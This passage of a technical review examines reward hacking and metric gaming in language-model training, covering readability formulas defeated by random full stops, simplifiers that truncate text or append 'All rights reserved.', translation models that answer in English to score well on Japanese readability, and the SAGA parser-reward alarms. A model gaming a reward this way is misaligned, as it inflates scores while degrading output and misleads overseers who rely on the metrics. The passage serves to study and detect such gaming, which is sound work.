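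Soetedjo and colleagues propose a repair that needs no extra metrics. They arrange the scores in a table like the one for the four sentences about the meeting, with an entry $m_{ij}$ for candidate $i$ against stand-in reference $j$, and standardise it. Singular value decomposition then splits the table into a sum of simple patterns, from the strongest to the weakest. They keep the strongest $k$ patterns, on the theory that the weak ones are mostly noise, and choose the winner from the rebuilt table. With $k=1$, this amounts to replacing the plain average by a weighted one,

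$$\sum_j v_j\,m_{ij}$$

where the weight $v_j$ is larger for references that fit the dominant pattern of agreement.

When translations were selected by BLEURT, keeping one pattern lowered BLEURT from 61.1 to 60.1, raised BLEU from 21.8 to 22.3, and slightly raised COMET and COMETKiwi. The benefit to the other metrics shrank as $k$ went from one to three. When translations were selected by BLEU, the average of the other metrics fell at every setting. Further tests on German-to-English translation and on summaries of news articles gave similar results. The selecting metric's scores were inflated throughout, and the repair worked for neural metrics but was unreliable for overlap metrics.

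After the repair, 6.3 of the 7.4 points of BLEURT inflation remained, and BLEU was still 0.8 below its level without MBR. This is consistent with errors shared across the scores. If a metric consistently favours a certain style, that bias affects the whole table of scores and is likely to be part of the strongest pattern, so discarding the weaker patterns leaves it in place.

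## Text optimised for readability formulas

Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is from counts that a short program can make. They need no reference text, so researchers can use them as a reward on any document. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs to have reached:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59$$

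The following sentence has 20 words and 30 syllables: "The committee will check the new safety rules in April and send its final report to regional offices by June." Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 7.8 + 17.7 − 15.59, or 9.9. With a full stop after every fifth word, it becomes "The committee will check the. New safety rules in April. And send its final report. To regional offices by June." The first term drops to 1.95 and the grade to 4.1, although no word has changed. To get the same drop by choosing easier words, a writer would have to remove ten syllables, leaving only one-syllable words.

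The Flesch Reading Ease score uses the same two averages with different weights, and higher scores mean easier text. The full stops raise it from 60 to 75. Ehara (2026), in *Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts*, notes that anyone who knows the two averages can convert either score exactly into the other. A researcher who trains on one of these formulas therefore can't use the other as an independent measure.

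### Full stops at random

Kincaid and colleagues derived the grade formula in 1975 by testing 531 US Navy personnel on 18 passages from training manuals. People had written those passages, so the formula never had to distinguish a short sentence from a fragment. *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric* (Tanprasert and Kauchak, 2021) tested the formula on text where that distinction matters, by making simple, damaging changes to the output of five systems that simplify news sentences. The table gives the results for one system, Dress-Ls, with every sentence changed. SARI, a standard metric for simplification, scores the words a system adds, keeps and deletes against human simplifications.

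| Change to each sentence | Grade | BLEU | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.02 | 0.237 | 0.363 |
| Longest word replaced by "the" | 3.62 | 0.205 | 0.362 |
| Full stop inserted at random | 1.42 | 0.195 | 0.361 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.171 | 0.360 |

SARI barely changed because it averages three scores equally, and the deletion score stayed at about 0.98. That score contributes roughly nine-tenths of this system's SARI, and inserting stray full stops doesn't delete anything. BLEU fell, mostly because its precision on four-word sequences dropped from 0.138 to 0.100 when the full stops were added.

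The manipulation is harder to detect when fewer sentences are altered. Adding a random full stop to only 10% of sentences would have moved Dress-Ls ahead of the system with the best grade and lowered its BLEU score by 0.004. Tanprasert and Kauchak recommend reporting sentence length and syllables per word separately, along with the share of sentences that a system splits. The system that originally had the best grade averaged 12.4 words per sentence, against 23.1 in the source text, and never split a sentence. It must therefore have shortened sentences by deleting words, which could not be inferred from the grade alone.

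The formula also predicts people's judgements poorly on text that has not been optimised for it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) found a correlation of only 0.16 between the formula and people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. Using another count may not help much. *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification* (Cardon and Doğruöz, 2025) tested 1,066 linguistic features and eight formulas on 600 simplified sentences, and none had a correlation above 0.22 with people's ratings of simplicity. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) found that metrics based on language models do better, with rank correlations of up to 0.73 with human judgements.

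### From formula to reward

Wang, Sterman and colleagues (2024), in *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower*, wanted a two-billion-parameter model to rewrite scientific abstracts for people without a college degree. They first tried the Automated Readability Index as the only reward. It resembles the Flesch-Kincaid grade but counts characters instead of syllables:

$$\text{ARI} = 4.71\times\frac{\text{characters}}{\text{words}}+0.5\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}-21.43$$

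The model began shortening abstracts, sometimes to a single sentence. Both terms in the readability index are averages, so the index does not measure how much of the original remains.

The team replaced the readability index with two separate rewards, one for words that are common in Wikipedia and a smaller one for short sentences. For comparison, they also trained a model on the index and reported results from a version saved just before training became unstable. The index fell from 15.5 to 12.6 for that model and to 12.5 for the best model trained with the new rewards. The index-trained model's average sentence length fell from 20.6 words to 16.4, which by the formula accounts for 2.1 grades of the 2.9-grade drop. In the other model, shorter sentences account for only about half of the drop. Its words were also about 1.6 times as frequent in Wikipedia as the base model's, while the index-trained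 model's words were not significantly more common.

The new rewards also had a loophole. Some rewrites ended with stock phrases such as "All rights reserved." or "(show more)", and these became more common as training went on. In an abstract of ten 20-word sentences, adding "All rights reserved." cuts the average sentence length to 18.5 words and lowers the index by about three-quarters of a grade.

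Several of the usual signs did not reveal this. BERTScore against human-written summaries stayed between 0.62 and 0.64, and the researchers saw no repetition in the outputs they examined. Distribution shift was smaller in the index-trained model, even though its training was much less stable. Only 0.5% of its tokens fell outside the base model's top three choices, compared with 1.0% to 1.4% for the models with the new rewards. The team chose the index-trained model from just before the collapse, so its numbers look better than a later version's would. The spread in word frequency between sentences was a more specific measure and gave better warning. When it rose above about 0.6, stock endings had begun to accumulate. Wang and colleagues tried adding this measure to the reward, with limited success.

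The obvious remedy for lost content is to reward models for preserving meaning. Rahman, Irbaz and colleagues (2024), in *Health Text Simplification*, trained two models to simplify cancer information, using a reward that combined the Flesch-Kincaid grade with a score for similarity in meaning to the original.

| Model | Grade, before and after | SARI, before and after | ROUGE-L, before and after |
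|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 9.08 → 8.29 | 28.4 → 30.0 | 0.48 → 0.54 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 8.96 → 7.38 | 25.2 → 20.4 | 0.46 → 0.32 |

Under the same reward, only the second model meets the definition of divergence. But a low SARI score is ambiguous here, because low overlap with the references went with both clearer wording and lost meaning. GPT-4, which the team only prompted, scored 22.9. Three nurse practitioners compared its versions with human simplifications of the same sentences. They found GPT-4's easier to understand in 51% of cases and the human ones in 38%, but they preferred the human versions for preserving meaning by 55% to 10%.

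*RLDE* (Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-editing program whose reward combines Flesch Reading Ease with measures of fluency and grammar. The program preserved 93% of the meaning when it was penalised for shortening the text and changing its meaning, and 62% without that constraint. The 93% comes from the kind of similarity score that the penalty uses, so it is not independent evidence. The researchers acknowledge this problem, which they call reward circularity, and also report measures from outside the reward. On an unfamiliar dataset, SARI rose from 26.5 for the unedited text to 42.1 for the edited text, and human raters gave the edits 4.9 out of 5 for preserving meaning.

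*Keep it Simple* (2021) trained its simplifier on the Flesch-Kincaid grade and used the Lexile score only for evaluation, because Lexile's code is not public. This accidentally gave it a held-out measure. But Lexile also depends on sentence length, so some of the sentence splitting that lowers the Flesch-Kincaid grade would also lower the Lexile score.

*Right at My Level* (2026) replaces the formula with a reward for the share of content words at or below the reader's level. A generator can no longer raise its score by adding full stops, but it can still do so by deleting hard words. If eight of ten content words are easy enough, deleting the other two raises the share from 0.8 to 1. The paper relies on additional rewards for meaning and coherence to prevent this.

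### Why GRPO follows the noisier reward

Adding a second reward helps only if it influences training. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained three models of about three billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The two rewards were BLEURT and jReadability, a formula for learners of Japanese. For each English sentence, GRPO sampled eight translations and used the sum of the two scores as the reward.

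Both rewards have the same nominal weight, but their influence depends on how much they vary. If a translation that is far easier to read gains 0.3 on one scale and a far worse translation loses 0.1 on the other, the sum goes up. Ichihara and colleagues prove that, for large groups, the correlation between reward $R_i$ and the credit $A$ that a translation receives is

$$\text{corr}(R_i,A)=\frac{\sigma_i^2+\text{cov}(R_1,R_2)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma}$$

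where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ that of the sum. Over the test translations, jReadability had a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 and BLEURT one of roughly 0.07. If the two were unrelated, the correlation with the credit would be 0.94 for readability and 0.33 for BLEURT.

The problem gets worse if easier translations tend to have lower BLEURT scores. The numerator for BLEURT turns negative once the correlation between the two rewards falls below −0.07/0.2, or −0.35. Below that value, the updates favour translations with lower BLEURT, even though BLEURT is half of the reward.

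The remedy, MO-GRPO, standardises each of the two rewards within the group before adding them, which gives them equal influence. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, then compared each trained model's translations with its base model's, taking both accuracy and readability into account.

| Model | Training | jReadability | BLEURT | Judge's preference over base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.67 | 0.65 | – |
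| | GRPO | 0.90 | 0.60 | 35.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.66 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina | None | 0.70 | 0.66 | – |
| | GRPO | 0.86 | 0.62 | 66.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.76 | 0.69 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.66 | 0.67 | – |
| | GRPO | 0.74 | 0.65 | 53.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

### Translations in the wrong language

The GRPO-trained Llama model scored high on Japanese readability because it wrote in English. When asked to translate a sentence about technology and working from home, it wrote "Over the past ten years, our lives have changed a lot because of technology", which scored 0.99.

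The formula itself makes this possible. As PyPI, the Python package index, gives it, the score before rescaling is

$$11.724-0.056L-0.126K-0.042N-0.145V-0.044P$$

where $L$ is the average number of words per sentence, and $K$, $N$, $V$ and $P$ are the percentages of Chinese-origin words, native Japanese words, verbs and particles. KAKEN's *Development of a text readability assessment system to support reading activities*, a page in Japan's database of research grants, explains that the designers fitted the formula mainly to textbooks for learners of Japanese. Every ingredient of a Japanese sentence lowers the score. If the program recognises none of the 14 English words as Japanese words, verbs or particles, the sentence scores 10.9, while the scale's easiest band ends at 6.5.

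BLEURT should have prevented this, but the English sentence still scored 0.57 on it. The Japanese translation from the MO-GRPO model scored 0.69 on BLEURT and 0.40 on readability, so the English sentence has the higher plain sum, 1.56 to 1.09. Standardising the scores shrinks that lead but does not necessarily remove it. Using the standard deviations above, the English sentence is about 3.0 standard deviations higher on readability and only 1.7 lower on BLEURT.

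Ichihara and colleagues also counted wrong-language outputs in a second experiment, on English-to-Chinese translation. The readability reward was TRank, a neural network that scores the difficulty of text in many languages, so the problem isn't confined to handwritten formulas. The figures below are for Llama.

| Training | Not in Chinese | Not in Chinese, with a penalty in the reward |
|---|---|---|
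| None (base model) | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% |

The team calculated these percentages by running a free language detector and comparing the number of outputs it recognised as Chinese with the 851 reference translations it recognised as Chinese. Detectors make mistakes, especially on short texts, so some of the base model's 14.7% may be false alarms, but such mistakes can't explain the rise to 68.7%.

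The penalty gave a very bad readability score to any output that the detector did not recognise as Chinese. Because the detector was now part of the reward, its count of 1.2% was no longer independent evidence, but the judge was still outside training. The judge's preference for the GRPO model over the base model rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, and BLEURT rose from 0.62 to 0.70. With the penalty, the GRPO model went from clearly worse than the base model to clearly better, which is good evidence that the wrong language had caused most of the damage.

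Checking the output language takes almost no computing power and needs no references, so it is worth doing on every output, including the base model's. In a follow-up with larger models, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters scored 0.89 for Japanese readability and only 0.59 on BLEURT before GRPO training. Those scores are almost the same as the smaller Llama's after it had learned to write English, so the larger model may already have been answering in the wrong language. Comparing scores before and after training would not reveal this, because GRPO changed them only to 0.92 and 0.57.

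### When BLEURT and the judge disagree

The result for Sarashina, a model built for Japanese, is harder to interpret. GRPO raised the model's readability from 0.70 to 0.86 and lowered its BLEURT score from 0.66 to 0.62, nearly the same drop as Llama's. But the judge preferred the trained model 66% of the time, compared with 35.6% for Llama. With about 1,000 test sentences, that difference is too large to be due to chance.

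BLEURT was part of the reward, so it isn't an independent measure here. Its fall still shows that training sacrificed some BLEURT for readability, but this doesn't necessarily mean the translations got worse. The instruction asked for easily readable Japanese, while the references are ordinary translations, so a plainer word can move the text away from the reference and still make it better for the intended reader. BLEU fell for a similar reason when Shu and colleagues trained translation models on BLEURT.

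The judge is the only measure in the table that was not used in training, which is a reason to give it more weight, but it can still be wrong. Ichihara and colleagues had no human ratings to check it against. Cachola and colleagues tested five other language models as judges of readability and found correlations of 0.45 to 0.56 with people's ratings, much better than the Flesch-Kincaid grade. But those ratings concerned how easy English summaries were to read, not whether a translation was accurate. A judge may also miss an omission in a smooth sentence, and learned metrics can miss the same errors.

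The Qwen results are another reason for caution. MO-GRPO changed Qwen's readability by 0.01 and left its BLEURT score unchanged, yet the judge preferred the trained model 88.8% of the time. Either the translations improved in some way that neither reward measures, or the judge was responding to something irrelevant, such as formatting.

Comparing only with the base model also hides a possibility that fits Sarashina well, which is that training helped at first and then went too far. The judge preferred the MO-GRPO version to the base model more often (76.8%), and that version had a readability of only 0.76. The team also varied the number of translations that GRPO sampled for each sentence:

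| Translations per sentence | jReadability | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

Readability and BLEURT scores both rose with two samples. With more samples, readability kept rising while BLEURT fell below its starting value. The judge did not rate these versions, so it is unknown whether quality suffered or at what point.

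The evidence supports calling Llama's result metric gaming and leaving Sarashina's open. A detector that flags every fall in BLEURT would treat the two alike, and one that relies on the judge would clear Sarashina completely. Bilingual readers could settle Sarashina's case by checking its translations against the English for missing content, starting with those that the judge preferred but that scored lower on BLEURT. The judge is probably right if the trained model has mostly swapped formal words for plain ones. If it has dropped clauses, as Llama did with the part about working from home, it has raised its readability score by leaving out content.

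## Nordic text rewarded by a grammar parser

*SAGA*, published in August 2026 by a team in Sweden and Iceland, turns several of these signs into an automatic alarm. The paper describes how to train language models to write more grammatical Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian. Such training usually relies on people's choices between pairs of texts. These languages have few such data but do have good parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, so the team used parsers as the reward. They expected models to learn to fool the parser and checked every trained model against fixed limits.

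### From parse trees to preferences

Most of the experiments use GPT-SW3, a Nordic language model with 1.3 billion parameters. It reads the first four to six tokens of a real sentence and writes 16 continuations. For Danish and Norwegian, the spaCy parser then checks each sentence, which passes if it has a single main verb, a subject and at least five tokens. A continuation with no passing sentence scores −1. Every other continuation scores

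$$R = 0.5+0.5\,(0.5c+0.3d+0.2m)$$

where $c$ is the share of its sentences that pass and $d$ is the average depth of their parse trees, divided by five and capped at 1. The last term, $m$, is the moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR), here with a window of 20 tokens. It gives the model a reason not to repeat one safe sentence.

For Icelandic the team used Greynir, a parser with a written grammar that rejects sentences with the wrong case or agreement. The reward is

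$$R = 0.8\,(0.5+0.5\,c\,s)+0.2m$$

where $s$ is Greynir's own score for the parse, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1.

The training method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which learns from pairs of continuations. With $y_w$ as the better one and $y_l$ as the worse one, the loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

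where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Lowering the loss makes the better continuation more probable relative to the worse one, using the base model's probabilities as the starting point. The better continuation is the highest-scoring of the 16. The worse one is whichever lower-scoring continuation lies closest to two standard deviations below the average. The team discards pairs whose scores differ by less than a threshold, which is 0.15 for Danish and Icelandic. After each pass of training, the model writes new continuations for the next.

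A passing Danish continuation scores at least 0.5, so it beats a failing one by at least 1.5, ten times the threshold. About 31% of the base model's Danish continuations failed, or five in 16, so most pairs probably contain one passing and one failing continuation. The diversity term can change a Danish score by at most 0.1, which is never enough to create a pair by itself, but it can determine which of the passing continuations the model learns to imitate.

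### Three alarms

The main alarm compares the reward parser with Stanza, a parser from Stanford that plays no part in the reward. If $a$ is the reward parser's acceptance rate, and $c'$ and $d'$ are Stanza's versions of coverage and depth, then

$$\text{gap} = a-(0.6c'+0.4d')$$

The alarm flags a model if the gap is above 0.20, its MATTR is more than 0.10 below the base model's, or its repetition rate for runs of four tokens is above 0.15.

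The gap is an acceptance rate minus a quality score, so it can be large even when the parsers agree. If both accept every sentence, then $a=c'=1$ and the gap is $0.4(1-d')$. This exceeds 0.20 when the average tree depth is below 2.5, so a model that wrote correct but very simple sentences could set off the alarm.

The gap can also be small when the text is bad. In Norwegian, the team tried ordinary supervised training before the parser reward. The base model passed the reward parser 66.5% of the time, and the worst of the resulting models passed 28.8%. That model's gap was only 0.016 because its text also scored low on Stanza.

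### What the Danish alarms caught

The team removed the safeguards from the Danish version one at a time to see which ones mattered. Perplexity in this table measures how poorly a model predicts 500 real Wikipedia sentences, so lower is better. It tests how well the model still handles ordinary Danish and does not score the text the model generates.

| Danish model | Passes reward parser | Gap | Perplexity |
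|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, four passes | 99.5% | 0.10 | 19.8 |
| Without the threshold for pairs | 95.5% | 0.09 | 32.7 |
| Without the diversity term | 98.5% | 0.22 | 32.5 |
| Reward of pass or fail only | 69.0% | 0.29 | 54.3 |

Removing the diversity term reduced the number of passing continuations by two out of 200, which nobody would notice from the reward parser alone. Stanza's quality score (the acceptance rate minus the gap) was 0.77 without the term and 0.90 for the full method, which is the kind of loss the alarm was meant to detect.

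But the model crossed the limit by only 0.02. If the difference between the parsers has a standard deviation of about 0.3 across continuations, the standard error over 200 continuations is $0.3/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.021. A larger GPT-SW3 model, with 6.7 billion parameters, stayed under the limit with a gap of 0.197. A sample of this size can't reliably distinguish the two models, although only the smaller one counts as gaming the reward.

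The rise in perplexity is evidence that dropping the diversity term did some harm. However, dropping the threshold for pairs raised perplexity just as much, and that model had the smallest gap in the table. Higher perplexity shows that training made the model worse at ordinary Danish, whether or not it also learned to exploit the parser.

The pass-or-fail reward triggered all three alarms. MATTR fell from 0.90 to 0.66, and 32.7% of four-token runs were repeats. Although the text had clearly degenerated, the reward parser accepted 69% of continuations, the same share as for the base model. Training was meant to raise that share, so this looks more like a failed attempt at gaming than the severe hacking the paper calls it.

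Another Danish model, trained on the parser reward alone, is a clearer case of damage. The gap alarm fired, but the reward parser's success rate had fallen from 69% to 61%. Each failed continuation loses at least 1.5 points of reward, which deeper trees in the successful ones are unlikely to have offset. The optimised metric therefore almost certainly fell, whereas metric gaming requires it to rise. MATTR dropped from 0.903 to 0.831, within the permitted drop of 0.10. An alarm that also required the success rate to exceed the base model's would have classified this model correctly.

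### Two parsers taught from the same sentences

*SAGA* describes Stanza as having different training data from the reward parser, but this is doubtful for Danish. Alexandra Institute's guide to Danish language software, *Dependency Parsing & Noun Phrase Chunking*, lists both spaCy and Stanza as trained on the Danish Dependency Treebank, a collection of sentences with their structure marked. Stanford NLP's list of ready-made Stanza models, *Model Performance*, includes no other Danish model. The only model it lists for Bokmål, the main written form of Norwegian, was trained on the same Norwegian treebank as the team's spaCy parser.

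Unless the team trained its own version of Stanza, the two Danish parsers were trained on the same annotated sentences. They are different programs and will make some different mistakes. But if the treebank lacks a certain kind of bad sentence, both may accept it, and a model could exploit that weakness without widening the gap between their scores. Stanza's success rate for Danish rose from 86% to 99% after two passes. This is encouraging, but the same result from a parser with separate training data would be stronger confirmation.

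### An alarm that rang before training

For Icelandic, the team had a second parser trained on different data, but ran into the opposite problem because the data was too different. Stanza's Icelandic model was trained on the Icelandic Parsed Historical Corpus. *SAGA* dates the corpus's texts from the 10th to the 18th century, while CLARIN-IS's *Icelandic Parsed Historical Corpus (IcePaHC)* dates them from the 12th to the 21st. The reward parser, Greynir, handles modern Icelandic, and the training prompts came from modern text. Even before training on the reward, the base model had a gap of 0.465, more than twice the limit.

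The team attributes this to domain shift, meaning that a tool performs worse on text unlike its training data. In *Evaluating a Universal Dependencies Conversion Pipeline for Icelandic* (2023), Arnardóttir, Hafsteinsson and colleagues trained a parser on the same historical corpus and tested it on modern parliamentary speeches. It attached 55% of tokens to the right word with the right grammatical label. Stanza's model scores 83% on test sentences from the historical corpus. The parsers differ, so domain shift may not explain the whole 28-point difference, but it probably explains much of it.

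Stanford NLP also lists a Stanza model trained on modern Icelandic, which scores 79% on its own test sentences. Using it would have reduced the mismatch. The team valued the historical model because its texts come from a different period and don't overlap with the training data. This lowers the risk of shared errors but makes the parser less reliable on modern sentences.

Domain shift may not be the only reason for the large gap. On a separate set of 400 prompts, Stanza accepted 75.8% of the base model's continuations but gave them an average quality score of only 0.364, a difference of 0.39 between two figures from the same parser. A continuation is accepted if one sentence passes, while the quality score also depends on the other sentences and on tree depth. Part of the Icelandic gap therefore seems to come from how the formula combines its components. Measuring the gap on sentences written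 by Icelanders would show how much of it is unrelated to any model.

Because the fixed limit was useless, the team switched for Icelandic to a rule based on the direction of change. A model counts as gaming the reward if its success rate on Greynir rises while its success rate on Stanza falls below the base model's. This rule is close to the definition of divergence, and it cancels any bias that affects the base and trained models equally.

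| Icelandic model | Greynir (reward) | Stanza | Gap | Marked as hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.4% | 75.8% | 0.465 | – |
| DPO on corrupted sentences | 59.7% | 76.5% | 0.415 | no |
| GRPO | 74.8% | 74.8% | 0.488 | yes |
| Score-conditioned DPO | 82.7% | 71.8% | 0.491 | yes |
| SAGA, one pass | 88.7% | 80.3% | 0.462 | no |
| SAGA, one pass with anchor | 85.1% | 75.3% | 0.466 | no |
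| SAGA, two passes | 85.4% | 72.0% | – | no |

GRPO and score-conditioned DPO generate and score new continuations at every training step. Score-conditioned DPO also weights each pair according to the better continuation's score. The anchor in the sixth row is a penalty for making the better continuation less probable than it was under the base model.

The paper concludes from this comparison that the methods that sample during training game the Icelandic reward and that SAGA does not. But two of SAGA's rows also meet the rule for being marked, and the paper doesn't mark them. After the second pass, SAGA's Greynir rate was 15 points above the base model's and its Stanza rate was 3.8 points below. Score-conditioned DPO, which the paper does mark, had a Stanza rate 4.0 points below the base model's. The two Stanza rates, 72.0% for SAGA and 71.8% for DPO, differ by one continuation out of 400.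 The version of SAGA with the anchor had a Stanza rate half a point below the base model's.

The team noticed that the second pass had made things worse and, with the second parser's help, sensibly decided to use only the first. But if 71.8% is evidence of gaming, so is 72.0%, and the method can't be immune to a problem that appears when it runs for one more pass.

The Greynir rate of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model without special Nordic training, rose from 55.0% to 86.6% after one pass of SAGA. The team flagged the model because its gap of 0.563 was well above the 0.41 to 0.47 of the other Icelandic models in that comparison. Without knowing the gap before training, it is hard to tell whether Phi-4 learned to exploit Greynir or had always written Icelandic that the historical parser scored poorly.

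### A fall of four continuations

GRPO ended one point below the base model on Stanza, which is four continuations out of 400. The standard error of the difference between two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each from $n$ continuations, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.758\times0.242+0.748\times0.252}{400}}\approx0.030$$

The fall is therefore a third of its standard error. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt could reduce the standard error, but a net loss of four continuations would be convincing only if almost none had changed in the other direction.

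The rise on the reward parser, 4.4 points on 200 prompts, is also uncertain, with a standard error of 4.5. A model unchanged by training would have an even chance of scoring higher on Greynir and the same chance of scoring lower on Stanza. Because the two tests used different prompts, it would do both about a quarter of the time. GRPO's result is no better evidence of gaming. Its average quality score from Stanza rose from 0.364 to 0.384 on the 400 prompts.

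For score-conditioned DPO, the rise of 12.3 points on Greynir is almost three standard errors, so it is very likely real. The fall of 4.0 points on Stanza is only 1.3 standard errors. Stanza's average quality score barely changed on the 400 prompts, going from 0.364 to 0.360. On the 200 prompts used for the reward parser, subtracting the gap from the acceptance rate gives a Stanza score that rose from 0.24 to 0.34. The model may have gamed Greynir, but the Stanza results show a fall, almost no change or a rise, depending on which measure is used.

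SAGA's own improvement has a similar weakness. Its first pass raised the Stanza rate by 4.5 points, or about 1.5 standard errors, and the average gain over three training runs was 3.3 points. SAGA's first pass also finished 8.5 points above score-conditioned DPO on Stanza, a difference of 2.8 standard errors. This is good evidence that Stanza accepts text from SAGA's model more often than text from the DPO model, but the evidence that either model moved away from the base model is much weaker.

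More prompts would help, and they need no human labels. For a four-point fall to equal two standard errors, the team would need about 1,000 continuations from each model, and for a one-point fall, about 15,000. Alternatively, the team could count only falls of at least two standard errors, which is about six points with 400 continuations. None of the models in the table would then be flagged.

A further rise on Greynir would also have limited meaning. Greynir rejected 11.7% of 300 correct modern Icelandic sentences, often because they were verbless fragments of the sort found in parliamentary records, so real text passes about 88% of the time. SAGA's first pass had already matched that rate at 88.7%, just as the captioning models had matched human writing on CIDEr.

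### Choosing settings with the second parser

The team used Stanza's success rate on held-out prompts to choose the Icelandic settings, including the pair threshold, anchor strength and number of passes. Stanza was not part of the reward, but the team used it in selecting the generator, so for Icelandic it is no longer an independent measure as defined here.

Choosing by a noisy score creates two kinds of bias, one of which comes from luck. In a test of six thresholds, the Stanza rates ranged from 74.0% to 80.8%, with no steady pattern as the threshold rose. Each rate has a standard error of about 2.1 points. If all six settings were equally good, the best would still be expected to score about 1.27 standard errors, or 2.7 points, above their average. The actual best was 3.7 points above. Reporting its score on the same prompts used to choose it would overstate its quality.

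Fresh prompts remove this bias, and the team fixed its settings before computing the final results. But new prompts don't remove the other bias, which comes from Stanza's consistent mistakes. If the historical parser gives higher scores to old-fashioned word order, settings that produce it will score best on the first set of prompts and score well again on the next. The effect is surely much weaker than that of training on Stanza directly, because the team chose among a handful of settings rather than adjusting millions of weights. It is still enough to make the 4.5-point gain somewhat larger than it would have been if measured with a parser that wasn't used to choose the settings.

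The six-threshold test also casts doubt on the idea that SAGA resisted gaming because its training pairs were filtered. With no threshold and no anchor, the model reached 85.6% on Greynir and 80.8% on Stanza, about as good as the final version. By contrast, DPO on ready-made pairs of correct and corrupted sentences lowered the Greynir rate by more than ten points. Learning from the model's own continuations seems to have mattered more than filtering.

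The team chose the Danish and Norwegian settings by the reward parser's score, not Stanza's. Stanza's independence is still in doubt for those languages because of the shared treebanks.

In a further check on the Icelandic text, the share of words found in BÍN, a database of Icelandic word forms, rose by 0.8 percentage points. This increase could be due to chance (p = 0.059).

### What native speakers preferred

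The remaining independent measure is human judgment, which for Icelandic supports SAGA much more strongly than the parsers do. Three native speakers compared the base model's continuations with SAGA's for 43 prompts, without knowing which was which. They preferred SAGA's 83 times and the base model's 21 times, with 25 ties, so SAGA won 80% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

The improvement seems to have been more in fluency than in grammar. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the Icelandic continuations on five-point scales, grammaticality rose by 0.01 and fluency by 0.51. Claude Fable 5, judging 25 other pairs, gave increases of 0.04 and 0.84, though it had already rated the base model's grammar at 4.28, which left limited room for improvement. The parser reward made the text better in readers' eyes, but apparently not in the way the team intended.

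Length may be part of that route. One of the Norwegian examples starts with the words for "A blank stare was the first thing the mother". The base model adds only the word for "noticed", while the trained model's continuation describes how she had come into the living room after finding her son lifeless. The second continuation gives a parser a fuller sentence to analyse, and a reader may also prefer it simply because it has more content. Average lengths for the two models would show how often this happened.

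Danish speakers preferred SAGA in 69% of the comparisons that had a winner, across 44 prompts. They rated its grammar 0.70 points higher and its fluency 0.50 points higher, so in Danish the training improved the qualities the reward was meant to encourage. But the speakers often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.12, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

In Norwegian, the reward parser's success rate rose by 28 points, as much as in Danish, and Stanza's rose from 89.0% to 97.5%. The gap was 0.156 and the repetition rate fell from 0.022 to 0.003, so no alarm fired. But the August version of the paper, with six speakers judging each pair, claims a preference for SAGA only in Danish and Icelandic. An earlier version, with five speakers per pair, reported a 60% preference in Norwegian. With human preference as the independent measure, the Norwegian result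 meets the definition of divergence.

That doesn't make it gaming. In the earlier version, speakers had rated the base model's Norwegian grammar at 4.70 out of 5, which left little improvement to notice, and 49 pairs might miss a small one. But 33.5% of the base model's continuations had failed the reward parser. If readers saw almost nothing wrong with the grammar, many of those failures must have been fragments or unusual constructions, and training the model to avoid them would raise the score without improving the text much for readers.

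The speakers compared only SAGA with the base model. They saw no text from GRPO, score-conditioned DPO or the Danish models that set off the alarms, so there are no human judgements of whether the flagged models wrote worse than the others. The team chose the thresholds itself, and an earlier version of the paper allowed MATTR to fall by 0.15 instead of 0.10.

SAGA training also reduced the share of exactly correct answers on a test of factual recall from 24.5% to 14.3%. None of the three alarms covered this loss. A parser accepts a false sentence as readily as a true one, and speakers choosing the better continuation of a few words have little reason to check whether it is true.

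## Answers rewarded for passing formatting and wording checks

Chatbot users often attach conditions to a request, such as a word limit, a set number of bullet points or a ban on commas. A short program can check these without a reference text or a parser. Tests of verifiable instruction following therefore pair a request, such as "write a recipe for tiramisu", with one or more such conditions, and count how often a model's answers pass the checks, regardless of whether the recipe is usable.

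Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google built the most popular of these tests, IFEval, and described it in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). They wanted to avoid human evaluation, which is slow and hard to reproduce, and LLM judges, which are only as reliable as the judging model. IFEval has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint. A prompt passes on the strict score if the answer, as written, meets every constraint. The loose score also accepts an answer that would pass without its bold markers, first line or last line, so that an opening like "Sure, here it is:" doesn't cause a failure. In November 2023, GPT-4 passed 77% of the prompts on the strict score.

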